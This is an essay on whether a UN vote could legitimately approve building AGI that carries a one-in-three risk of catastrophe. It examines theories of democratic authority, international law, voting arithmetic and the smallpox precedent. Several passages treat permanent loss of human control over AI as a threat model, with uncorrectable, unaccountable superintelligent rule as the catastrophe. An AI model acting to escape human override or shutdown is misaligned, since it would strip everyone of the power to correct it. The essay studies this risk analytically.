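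Christiano's account does not settle whether a fair vote could authorise a gamble with everyone's life. He accepts that an assembly can commit serious injustices and keep its authority as long as it does not publicly treat anyone as an inferior, and a gamble that exposes everyone to the same danger does not do that. The other kind of catastrophe, permanent loss of human control, is easier to judge because it would end everyone's equal say for good. If an assembly cannot vote to abolish the right to vote, it is hard to see how it could vote for a one-in-three risk of losing it. Assemblies do take smaller risks with democracy, for instance when they go to war, so a defender of the vote could reply that the risk only has to be small enough, but one in three is not small.

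Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, raises another objection to Christiano. As Christiano reports it, if mistreating vulnerable groups can defeat democratic authority, then democracy seems to have no authority of its own and we are just judging outcomes. Christiano answers that something can be valuable in itself but only under certain conditions, as a promise might bind unless it is a promise to do something terrible. The reply is coherent, but it means that even a perfectly equal vote on AGI would have authority only if what it decided also met some condition.

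### Authority as a service

On Joseph Raz's "service conception", an authority is legitimate when following its instructions helps people act on the reasons they already have better than using their own judgement would. A hiker who wants to get home safely is more likely to do so by following the mountain guide, and that is enough to give the guide authority on the mountain. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that the hiker need not understand the guide's reasoning, but only be able to judge the guide's record.

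The account supports a vote fairly well in the case of developers. A vote takes the decision away from the most optimistic developer, so a developer who sincerely wants what is best for humanity will usually come closer to achieving it by following the majority. This holds only if voters' errors are fairly independent and most voters have no stake in building AGI.

The farmer has different reasons, such as keeping their children alive, and the vote gives them no instruction to follow. The UN could help only by judging the danger better than the farmer can and caring about the same things, and it might do only the first. On Raz's account, an institution may have authority over only some people and on only some subjects. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* uses the phrase "authority gaps" for laws that a state makes and enforces but that do not morally bind the people they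 are aimed at. A vote on AGI could bind every laboratory and still have no authority over anyone else.

Nobody can check a body's record on building AGI, because nobody has built it, and a wrong decision might leave no one alive to notice. The body could establish a record on things people can check, such as whether its experts correctly forecast which models would turn out to be dangerous. A vote held after ten years of accurate forecasts would have a much stronger claim to legitimacy than one held without that record.

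A vote to build AGI may lack legitimacy even if catastrophe is avoided. Rost tests whether a superintelligence could ever have legitimate authority over people on six dimensions, including accountability, the ability to correct it, and freedom from domination, and finds structural failures on four. One reason is that people could no longer judge the performance of something so much more capable than themselves, which even Raz's undemanding test requires. Rost is writing about rule by machines, not a vote to build them. But delegates who approve AGI may also be approving whatever rules afterwards, and Raz's account would give them no authority to do that.

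### Procedures that tend to get things right

Estlund agrees with Christiano that fairness matters, but thinks it can't be all that makes a decision legitimate. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence, because nobody has any, yet we don't replace elections with coin tosses. So we must also expect votes to find good answers more often than chance would. On his view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that tends to get things right, and it keeps that authority, within limits, even when the procedure gets things wrong.

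The procedure has to be the most accurate of those that every qualified point of view can accept, even if others are more accurate. Estlund disqualifies only views such as the crazy and the vicious, for instance the belief that one's own race should rule the others. A council of the best AI scientists might judge the risk better than the General Assembly, but many reasonable people would not accept that these scientists knew best.

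A vote that met this standard would look more like a trial than like most UN debates. The delegates would hear evidence from people with no stake in the outcome, opponents of building would cross-examine the companies' witnesses, and the delegates would argue with each other before deciding. The vote would also have to be more likely than a coin toss to reach the right decision, and it could easily fail this test if most delegates hoped for a share of the profits. Estlund (2011) concedes in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* that he has not said much in defence of the claim that real democracies tend to decide well.

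David Estlund has an answer to people who say they never consented to an authority. He argues that if someone offers you the chance to accept an authority and refusing would be morally wrong, your refusal has no effect, because you should not be able to escape an obligation by acting badly. He calls this normative consent. For example, it would be wrong to reject a decent jury system in a place that had no criminal courts. It may similarly be wrong for an AI company to reject a fair worldwide procedure for deciding about AGI when the alternative is that each company decides alone. If so, a vote against building AGI would bind the company even if it had never agreed to the procedure.

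Estlund limits the argument to authority, however, and says it does not extend to coercion or "other invasive actions". An act with a one-in-three chance of killing you is surely invasive. Normative consent therefore helps to establish that the developers have a duty to stop, but not that they may expose the farmer to the risk. To show that they may, a defender of the vote has to return to the requirement that the procedure be acceptable to every qualified point of view. People with those points of view would need to accept the procedure's power to take gambles of this size, as well as its fairness. Someone could, without being crazy or vicious, accept a jury that can send the wrong person to prison but reject one that can condemn the whole town.

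Criminal trials also carry a burden of proof. A jury that saw a one-in-three chance that the defendant was innocent would have to acquit. The UN has no such rule for catastrophic risks, and it would need one if delegates used the jury as their model.

### A standard for global institutions

The accounts so far were mostly written for states. Buchanan and Keohane wrote theirs for bodies like the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, and they begin by rejecting three simpler tests of legitimacy.

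On the oldest of these views, an international body is legitimate if states have agreed to it. But many states are undemocratic and abuse their own people, and an illegitimate government can't make an international body legitimate by agreeing to it. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a veto. Counting only democratic states is better, though a small democracy often can't stay out of a major institution without serious harm, so its agreement is hardly voluntary. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners, and there are so many steps between voters and international officials that voters have almost no influence over them. The world lacks the shared public debate, free press and institutions needed to build a full global democracy.

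Their own standard combines several conditions. The institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights, though not necessarily every one. It should not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It should provide what they call comparative benefit, meaning that no feasible alternative would provide its benefits significantly better. It should also show integrity, meaning no glaring gap between what it says it does and what it actually does. An institution that meets more of the last three conditions has a better claim to rule.

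The condition of ongoing consent would require more than a single vote on AGI, because states would need chances to reaffirm or withdraw their support while the work went on. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that member states might periodically renew the treaty behind an institution. A similar arrangement could work for AGI until the companies activated a system that nobody could shut down.

The human rights condition covers physical security, and few if any rights are less controversial than the right not to be killed. Whether a risk of death violates a person's rights even when the person survives is a question about individuals and is discussed in a later section.

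Comparative benefit depends on the alternatives. A UN decision would probably be better than leaving the matter to a few companies, but that is a modest achievement. Another alternative is a UN body that could only delay or forbid AGI, which might offer most of the same protection without the one-in-three risk of catastrophe.

Buchanan and Keohane illustrate a failure of integrity with the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell $64.2 billion of oil under sanctions to pay for necessities. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government, and UN bodies failed to follow their own rules for accountability. Contracts to build AGI would involve at least as much money. Buchanan and Keohane would also presume a body illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermined the goals that justify its existence. The UN exists above all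 to keep the world safe, so it would need a very good explanation for accepting a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

Outsiders can rarely check all this directly, so Buchanan and Keohane add requirements about information. The institution must publish reasons for its most important policies, let critics respond, and give outsiders such as campaign groups the information they need to question its goals as well as its performance. They compare this to buying a used car, where a seller who won't let a mechanic look under the bonnet gives the buyer good reason to suspect the worst. Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI systems is held by the companies that build them. A UN body that based its vote on documents it could not release would fail these requirements even if its judgement were sound.

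They allow that an institution might fall short on one or two conditions and still be legitimate if the alternative were grim enough and it had the means and the will to improve. Someone who expects an uncontrolled race to AGI could argue that a flawed UN body would therefore be good enough. That is a fair argument for letting such a body restrain the race, but a less convincing one for letting it approve the AGI development that made the race dangerous.

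The strongest argument against the vote draws on Buchanan and Keohane, who think no one yet knows exactly what global institutions should be for. They therefore make an institution's legitimacy depend on its ability to revise its goals as people criticise it and learn more. Their standard applies to institutions rather than single decisions, so a legitimate UN could make a mistaken decision about AGI and remain legitimate while it corrected the mistake. But if the decision led to a catastrophe, the UN would have no chance to correct it.

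### A decision nobody can reverse

People who lose a vote usually have another reason to accept the result, which is that they may win next time and reverse it. A new parliament can lower the taxes that an old one raised. *Democratic Legitimacy, Public Justification and Environmental Direct Action*, an article on environmental protest, identifies this reversibility as one of the central reasons why losers should accept defeat. Environmental damage often cannot be undone, so environmentalists have only one chance to prevent it. The article holds that this lends support to direct action, even against democratically legitimate policies. The argument may also apply outside environmental politics. If it holds for environmental damage, it holds more clearly for AGI, because people who blockaded a data centre after a yes vote could truthfully say that there might be no next election at which to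 make their case.

The argument needs a limit, because democracies make irreversible decisions all the time, such as flooding a valley for a reservoir or going to war. If irreversibility alone took away a government's authority to decide, no government could do either. But the people from the valley can still vote after the flood, so they can demand compensation, remove the government and stop the next reservoir. After extinction there would be no voters, and permanent loss of human control might leave everyone alive but make their votes worthless.

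A parliament that votes to abolish elections is a closer comparison than the dam. Most democrats would say that no majority, however large, can do this, because current voters have no right to take the vote away from future ones. Christiano's concern about groups that can never get their way suggests a similar limit, since after a loss of control everyone would be in such a group, including those who voted yes.

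Irreversibility also weakens the defence of fallible procedures. A person wronged by a good court can at least see that such courts do better over hundreds of cases than private revenge would. This defence assumes that there will be hundreds of cases. If a body accepted a one-in-three risk of extinction three times, humanity would have about a 30% chance of surviving all three, and after ten times the chance would be under 2%. Humanity may need to build AGI only once, but then no run of similar decisions could make up for a bad one, and this decision has to be defensible by itself.

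Delegates could make the decision less final by approving AGI in steps, with a new vote before each. Rost's test for correcting an AI system in a position of authority suggests that, at each step, identifiable human institutions would need the power to override the system or shut it down, and that using this power must not require abilities greater than their own. If a system reliably met that test, much of the one-in-three risk would disappear, and so would much of the objection. But the builders might not know which step was the last one they could reverse, and a new vote is useful only if a "no" can still stop the system.

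### Those who die while the world waits

Refusing to build AGI is also a collective decision, and for some people it is just as final. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would bring cures for some of the diseases that kill them, many people would die because of a vote to wait ten years. A later vote could reverse that decision, but it would not help an eighty-year-old who had died of cancer in the meantime.

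The UN also cannot avoid the choice by not voting, because that leaves the decision with the companies that are making it now. A body that could act and doesn't is responsible for what follows, whether the companies build AGI or stop.

This reply is right that irreversibility does not automatically favour waiting. Building AGI and waiting would each harm people who get only one chance. A legitimate body would therefore owe both groups a public justification, and seriously ill people would need a real place in its debates.

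Still, the two kinds of finality differ in a way that matters for legitimacy. Some people who lose an ordinary election die before the next one, and nobody thinks this frees everyone from the result. The losers have reason to accept defeat because their side will continue to exist, so others who share its view can take up the argument and win. After a decision to wait, patients' families, doctors and everyone else who wanted AGI sooner would still be there to change the decision, whereas after an extinction nobody on either side would be left to do so.

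A critic may say that this comfort means little to the patient, who dies because of the policy. Drug regulators face the same complaint. When they hold back a new medicine until its trials are finished, some patients die whom the medicine would have saved. Most people still accept the regulators' authority, mainly because the trials produce knowledge and come to an end. The comparison supports delaying AGI only if the delay does the same. A ten-year delay in which nobody studied how to control the technology would be much harder to justify to the people who died during it.

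Waiting can also become permanent. Another disaster, such as a nuclear war, might remove the chance to vote again. Or the first vote might create a worldwide ban with no way to lift it, which would bind all later voters just as building AGI and losing control of it would. A decision to wait is easiest to defend if it expires on a fixed date, when the body must vote again in public, and if the body says beforehand what evidence would change its answer.

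## What the United Nations can decide, and whom its votes represent

A vote that expires on a fixed date protects people only if some body can hold developers to it until then. The UN has no general power to do this. Its founding treaty, the Charter of 1945, divides a limited set of powers among several bodies and leaves the rest to states.

### Recommendations, orders and treaties

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss any matter the Charter covers, start studies, encourage the development of international law, and recommend measures for any situation it thinks likely to harm "the general welfare". AGI would easily qualify. But the Assembly must refer any question of peace and security that calls for action to the Security Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute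 the Council is handling unless the Council asks. Its main power to bind members is over money, because Article 17 lets it set the UN's budget and divide the bill among them. It could therefore require every state to help fund a study of AGI, but it could not order any state to stop building AGI.

An Assembly resolution can still affect the law indirectly. International law includes custom, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, held in an opinion on nuclear weapons that a resolution can be evidence of such a belief, depending on what it says and how states adopted it. The Assembly had passed resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal since 1961, but the Court found that these had not created a custom, because many states had voted against them or abstained, and some still relied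 on nuclear deterrence. A resolution in favour of AGI that passed over strong objections would be similarly weak evidence of a right to build it.

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every member agrees to carry out the Security Council's decisions. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. To impose measures under Chapter VII, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order states to cut off trade and communications with a country, or it can use armed force. In law, therefore, it could find that AGI development threatens the peace and order every state to halt it. The Charter's protection for domestic matters would not exempt a country's data centres, because it does not extend to enforcement measures. But China and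 the United States, where the leading developers work, both have vetoes, so the order would pass only if neither objected to stopping. Two governments in that position could also stop without the order, so its main effect would be to oblige other states to stop.

States can also write a treaty, which binds only those that join. In 2017, 122 states voted at a UN conference to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that it does not address the risk of extinction, though it requires its members to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. States could write a treaty to build AGI together and give up any claims against each other if it went wrong, but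 they could not give up the claims of a state that stayed out.

### Permission where nothing is forbidden

The UN's best-known power of authorisation is over the use of force. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but the Security Council can lift that prohibition, as it did in 1990 when it authorised a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

No rule of international law specifically forbids building AGI, so the UN has no such prohibition to lift. The International Court of Justice has applied the same principle to weapons, which it said are illegal because a rule prohibits them, not because nobody has authorised them. A company would therefore not need UN permission to train an AGI system, and a General Assembly vote for or against would not change its legal position.

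A yes vote might still have political effects. Hesitant governments could point to it when they funded the work, and states that had voted yes would find it awkward to complain later. The Security Council could in theory go further, but to approve AGI under Chapter VII it would have to find that building AGI would help maintain or restore peace, perhaps because a hostile state was close to building its own. Council members have read their powers broadly before, so this is not impossible. But Article 24 requires the Council to act in line with the UN's purposes, which include removing threats to the peace, and a one-in-three chance of catastrophe is a larger threat than any it has acted against.

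### The right to life

Even without a specific ban, general rules limit what states may do. The most important one here is Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, which says that nobody may be "arbitrarily" deprived of life. The United States has joined the Covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life binds every state anyway, as customary law, because states everywhere recognise it.

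The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) explains how the independent experts who monitor the Covenant interpret this article. They say a killing can be arbitrary even if domestic law authorises it. They also consider whether it was reasonable, necessary, proportionate and predictable, and whether the procedure was fair. A UN vote under published rules might answer the complaint that the gamble had no legal basis, but it would not make a one-in-three risk of killing everyone necessary or proportionate.

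On the Committee's reading, Article 6 also requires states to protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and a state can violate it even if the threat never leads to a death. States must regulate private companies as well as their own officials. They must also take steps so that activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, respect the right to life of people abroad when the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. The farmer in Malawi would therefore have a complaint against the United States if it let a Californian company take the gamble, but could not bring it to the Committee, because the United States has not accepted the procedure for individual complaints.

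The Committee also says that states should not develop autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless it has first been established that using them would comply with Article 6. A similar rule for AGI would require evidence of safety before building began, which a majority vote does not provide. The Committee adds that states must not develop or use nuclear weapons, which it considers incompatible with respect for the right to life.

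The nuclear powers don't accept this, and the Committee's comments, though influential with courts, do not bind states. The United States has long argued that the Covenant protects only people on its own territory. A government might add that a catastrophe is not "reasonably foreseeable" when some forecasters put its probability at zero. That argument has some force in the real world, but it fails in the example because the delegates' own advisers have told them the risk is one in three.

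Lawyers regard a few rules, such as the bans on slavery and genocide, as so basic that states cannot agree to set them aside. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that conflicts with one of these peremptory norms is void. The Human Rights Committee describes the obligations in Article 6 as peremptory. If it is right, no treaty or resolution could make an arbitrary killing lawful. But delegates who thought the benefits of AGI outweighed the danger would deny that the risk was arbitrary, and calling the rule peremptory does not settle that disagreement.

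The Security Council might also be able to override the Covenant through Article 103 of the Charter, which says that members' obligations under the Charter prevail over their obligations under other treaties. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar argument in the *Al-Jedda* case of 2011, about a man whom British forces had held in Iraq for more than three years without charge. It found that the Council had not required Britain to detain people in this way, so the man's right to liberty still applied. Britain's highest court had taken the opposite view four years earlier. If the European court was right, a resolution that merely permitted AGI would leave the right to life in force, because a state could comply with both the resolution and that right by not building AGI.

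### The opinion on nuclear weapons

In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Because the Court accepted that these weapons could destroy "all civilization", its answer is the nearest thing to a ruling on a technology as dangerous as the AGI in the example. In the Court's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), all fourteen judges agreed that no rule specifically authorises the use of nuclear weapons, and eleven found no complete ban on it. They split seven to seven on the central question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but it could not say whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

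This could give some support to a government that wanted to build AGI. If the law does not completely ban weapons that could end civilisation, it would be surprising if it banned a technology with mostly peaceful uses. The judges also declined to estimate the danger that one nuclear strike would lead to many more, although some states had argued that this danger made any strike disproportionate. They said only that states should bear such risks in mind, which in effect left the assessment to the states that create the risk.

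But the Court was answering a question about war, and it held that the law of armed conflict decides whether a killing in war is arbitrary. That law tolerates some civilian deaths, but someone who builds AGI to make the world richer cannot rely on it. The Court discussed a state's survival in the context of self-defence, which under the Charter is a response to an armed attack. A rival's research programme is not an armed attack, even if a government claims that losing the race would threaten its survival. The Court also did not say that using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival is at stake.

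The same opinion confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other countries. Lawyers usually treat this as a duty of due diligence, meaning that a government must take reasonable care but is not responsible for every accident. A country can consent to a risk from its neighbour, for example by letting it build a nuclear reactor near the border. On this basis, states that voted for AGI might lose their right to complain about the danger, but they could not give up Malawi's right if Malawi voted against.

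### Do states already have a duty to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law in Hong Kong, argue that existing law already requires governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They find the same idea in agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and conclude that it is now a general principle of international law.

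Druzin and colleagues then apply it to the right to life. The Human Rights Committee has considered threats to life that were ten to fifteen years away, in a complaint about rising seas in Australia. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people from dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir close to their homes. This duty covers the conduct of private companies and harm to people abroad. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states cannot wait for proof that AI could cause extinction before they regulate it.

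The weakest step is the claim that precaution is a general principle, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary evidence themselves. A World Trade Organization panel reported in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general principle. Some lawyers confine it to the environment, and the Human Rights Committee's comment on the right to life endorses it only in that context. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river, the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that precaution had shifted the burden of proof. The Australian case also gives the claim limited support, because the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly on the grounds that ten to fifteen years left Australia time to act.

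Critics of regulation add that it would give up assured benefits to avoid a speculative danger. Druzin and colleagues answer by citing Cass Sunstein. Although he is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, he accepts a large margin of safety when a risk could be catastrophic and its probability is unknown.

The precautionary principle matters most when nobody knows how large a risk is. If advisers tell the delegates that the chance of catastrophe is one in three, the ordinary duty to protect people from foreseeable threats is enough, and the disputed principle adds little. Governments today are somewhere between these two cases. They can find respectable forecasters who put the risk near zero, but it is hard to call the danger unforeseeable after the heads of two leading companies warned the Security Council in September about losing control of AI.

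Even if the duty exists, it is a duty to regulate, not to forbid. The Human Rights Committee asks for reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden on the state. Druzin and colleagues say that no aim could justify developing AI if it ended in human extinction. This is surely true, but delegates would be choosing a risk of extinction, not extinction itself. Governments accept some risk of death whenever they approve a vaccine or a power station, though none would approve a power station with a one-in-three chance of killing everybody nearby. If a state does owe this duty, a yes vote at the UN would not release it from the duty, and would be evidence that the state knew about the danger.

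### How few people a majority can contain

The Charter treats all member states as equals, so India, with 1.46 billion people, and Tuvalu, with 10,000, each have one vote in the Assembly. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, which is 129 states if all 193 vote.

By the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 129 smallest member states have about 720 million people, or 9% of a world population of 8.2 billion. They could approve AGI against the wishes of the other 64, which have 91%. Malawi, with 22 million people, would be among the 64. The table below gives the smallest share of the world's population whose governments could win or block a vote under different rules.

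| Vote | States needed | Smallest possible share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, two-thirds majority, all 193 voting | 129 | 9% |
| Assembly, simple majority, all 193 voting | 97 | 3% |
| Assembly, two-thirds majority, 119 voting | 80 | 2% |
| Blocking a two-thirds majority, all 193 voting | 65 | 1% |
| Security Council decision | 9, including all five permanent members | 25% |
| Security Council veto | 1 | 0.8% |

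The simple majority matters because the two-thirds rule covers only "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security. If delegates agreed to treat AGI as a question of economic development, 97 votes might be enough. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a resolution needs fewer yes votes to pass when more delegations abstain or stay away. The figure of 119 votes cast is realistic, since that is how many states voted yes or no on the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026.

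The coalitions in the table are extreme and unlikely to form. Small states disagree with each other as much as large ones do, and many would probably be cautious about a gamble from which they expected little profit. But a two-thirds majority does not by itself show that governments representing most of the world's people are in favour. Checking that would require adding up the populations of the states that voted for the resolution.

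Weighting votes by population would instead let seven governments decide for everyone, because India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil have more than half of the world's people. For most laws, the European Union avoids both problems by requiring the support of 55% of member states and 65% of the population. A similar rule at the UN would at least stop 9% of humanity from approving AGI for the rest, but changing the Charter's voting rules would need the agreement of all five permanent members.

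### Governments that nobody elected

Adding up populations assumes that each delegate speaks for the people at home. In China, Vietnam, North Korea, Cuba and Laos, one party holds power by law, and these five countries have about 19% of the world's people. The full share of people who cannot vote out their government is much larger, because many other rulers took power in a coup or hold elections they cannot lose.

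An unelected government might still represent its people's views on extinction fairly well, since its members want to live too. The greater worry is that rulers and their people may want different things from AGI. A ruler who depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers has to keep some of them content. A ruler who controlled an obedient AGI might need none of them, and so could accept a risk that the population would refuse. The people could not check what their delegate had said for them, or remove the government afterwards.

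Elections solve only part of this problem. Malawians voted out their president in 2020 and his successor in 2025, so the farmer has more control over the country's delegate than most people in the world have over theirs. But neither election was about AGI, and the farmer may back a party for its policy on fertiliser subsidies while disagreeing with it about the risk of extinction. Roughly half of Malawians are too young to vote. Taiwan's 23 million people have no seat in the Assembly, although Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, which are currently needed to train leading AI systems.

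### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly has voted on AI several times, and agreement has become harder. It adopted its first resolution on the subject in March 2024 without a vote. The United States led the negotiations, and more than 120 states co-sponsored the text. The resolution set out goals and principles but no rules, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note from the American Society of International Law.

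By November 2025 the United States was voting against UN resolutions on military AI. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved one such resolution by 166 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed. The United States had supported a similar text the year before. A resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

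In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of an independent scientific panel on the risks and impacts of AI. The United States and Paraguay voted no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states are missing from the count. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted yes. AP reported that the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She also complained about how the panel's members were chosen and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

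The complaint about the mandate is weak, because the Charter expressly lets the Assembly start studies and the panel can only report. The concern about authoritarian influence is more serious, and Ukraine raised a version of it when it abstained because of a Russian member of the panel. But the panel has two American members as well as two Chinese members, and its members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies.

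Delegates voting on AGI would mostly be reading this panel's report, so a government that expected an unfavourable report would have good reason to fight first over who sits on the panel.

The two opposing countries have only about 4% of the world's people, but one is home to several of the leading developers. An Assembly resolution could not have bound those developers, so the votes of the other 117 governments would have made little practical difference to them.

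### The last smallpox virus

The closest precedent for an international decision about a catastrophic risk concerns smallpox. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two laboratories, in Atlanta and near Novosibirsk in Russia, still hold the live virus. Keeping it allows research on vaccines and drugs, but it could escape or be stolen, and most people have no immunity.

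The WHO originally planned to destroy both stocks in 1993. It missed that date because the United States and other rich countries wanted more research, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, decided in 1996 that the stocks should be destroyed. It reaffirmed the decision in 1999 and again in 2011, when it also said that members still had to reach consensus on a date, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). They have never agreed on one, and the Atlanta laboratory still holds its stock. WHO inspectors visited it again in their latest round of checks, in April and May 2026.

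The United States and Russia kept their stocks of smallpox virus without having to win a vote, because the World Health Assembly was waiting for consensus on destroying them. A body that tried to stop AGI by consensus would give the same advantage to the countries already building it.

The countries holding smallpox virus also had a reasonable case for delaying its destruction. In 2018, American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, and most of the WHO's expert advisers thought that scientists still needed the live virus to develop another. Most thought safer vaccines did not require it, beyond the studies already approved, and they were divided about diagnostic tests. According to the WHO, by May 2024 member states were noting that the research had helped against mpox, a related disease, and should continue. The delay did produce useful medicines, which counts against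 the view that delay is always a way of avoiding a decision.

The decision also became less important. By 2016 scientists had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, and the Assembly had begun to discuss whether someone could use published information to make the smallpox virus the same way. Destroying the two known stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. Nobody could be sure there were only two, either, since workers at an American facility had found 16 forgotten vials in 2014, six of which contained smallpox virus. A ban on AGI would face a harder version of this problem, because software is easier to copy than a virus and the knowledge of how to build AGI would remain.

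Smallpox is a much smaller danger than the AGI in the example. Governments hold an estimated 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine, so even a bad outbreak would not threaten everyone. But the WHO controls research with the live virus in a way that no one controls AI. Its rules allow this research only at the two laboratories, and only with its prior permission. In 2018 its advisers assessed ten proposed projects, and the WHO approved them. International experts inspect both laboratories every two years.

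The WHO's oversight of smallpox research may be the closest existing example of an international body authorising dangerous research. Its rules on smallpox DNA are recommendations, which governments are supposed to write into their own law. The system has lasted because only two laboratories openly hold the virus and both their governments accept the arrangement. Few countries can build AGI today, so a similar arrangement may be possible while that remains true. It would have to start before anyone builds a dangerous system, because companies would keep training new models during a stalemate, whereas the smallpox virus stays in a freezer while governments disagree.

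## Imposing a risk of death on people who have not agreed

The WHO allows two laboratories to work with smallpox without asking the people who would catch the disease if the virus escaped. Few of them would mind, because the risk to each is tiny. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe is much larger, so even if the UN had full legal power to approve AGI, the farmer in Malawi could still complain that other people had endangered the farmer's life without permission.

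### Which risks wrong people

Everyone puts strangers at some risk. A driver may hit a pedestrian, and someone making toast may start a fire that kills the neighbours. If people could never impose a risk without permission, nobody could drive or make toast. But some risks clearly wrong people, even when no harm follows. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, discusses a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which one person plays Russian roulette on another. Even if the victim is asleep, the chamber is empty, and the victim never finds out, the player has violated the victim's rights. No amount of enjoyment for the player could justify the act, a bystander could use force to stop it, and a court could punish it.

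In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. He considered setting a limit on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, so that worse harms would need lower probabilities. But he saw no principled way to choose the limit. People who believe in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so they set no minimum size for harms that are certain. Trains and mines may endanger a passer-by as much as playing Russian roulette on him with enough empty chambers, but people allow trains and mines because they are more valuable. Nozick pointed out that somebody then has to decide which activities are valuable enough, and that without a government nobody has the right to. A defender of the UN vote could reply that the purpose of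 the vote is to make that decision.

One proposal is that people have a right only against high risks. Smith objects with a case in which someone picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping victim. Each revolver has six chambers, so the chance of death is one in 600,000. If the limit were one in 500,000, this would violate no right, which is hard to believe. David McCarthy holds instead that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify it, just as a dying person may take someone else's medicine in an emergency. Smith replies that a desire for toast would then be a good enough reason to override a right, which makes rights very weak.

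Smith proposes a right against acts that have harm as one of their normal results, meaning results that would need no special explanation. If a toaster killed the neighbours, we would look for an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If a game of Russian roulette killed someone, we would need no such explanation, however many revolvers there were.

These disagreements hardly matter at one in three, because the risk is above any limit that anyone would propose and, given the advisers' report, a catastrophe would need no special explanation. They matter more for the real decision, since some forecasters put the risk at about one in a million. A probability limit might allow a company to build AGI at that risk. On Smith's account, whether the company may build it would depend on whether loss of control is a normal result of training a system that its makers do not understand. Optimists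 would say that several safeguards would have to fail first, and that each failure would need explaining.

Nozick also asked whether payment could make a risky act permissible. Whoever imposes the risk could compensate either the people harmed or everyone exposed. It is difficult to compensate someone who has died, so he suggested a market in which people sell, while alive, the right to any compensation their estate would receive. Extinction would leave no estates or buyers to compensate, so the developers would have to compensate everyone in advance, including people who would not accept a one-in-three chance of death at any price.

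### Risks as a fair exchange

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to have other people expose us to risk, and asks when it can be overridden. If it were enough for total benefits to exceed total risks, a factory could poison its neighbours for the profit of people elsewhere. If each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, almost all traffic would stop, because a stranger's journey does nothing for me. But I do benefit from an arrangement that lets us both drive. People can also exchange different risks. For example, two towns may each accept a factory whose products the other uses.

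Such an exchange can still be unfair. One class might do all the dangerous work and end up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of sharing risks that leaves that person better off. Under this rule, the delegates would have to explain why it is acceptable to expose this particular farmer, and it would not be enough to say that the benefits to humanity exceed the risks.

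If most of the profits from AGI stayed in the United States and China, a farmer in Malawi would share fully in the danger but get little of the gain. A treaty could promise Malawi a share of the profits, although it might be hard to enforce against whoever controlled the AGI. Drivers put one another at similar risk, but Malawians put nobody in California at a comparable risk, and the world would be no fairer if they did.

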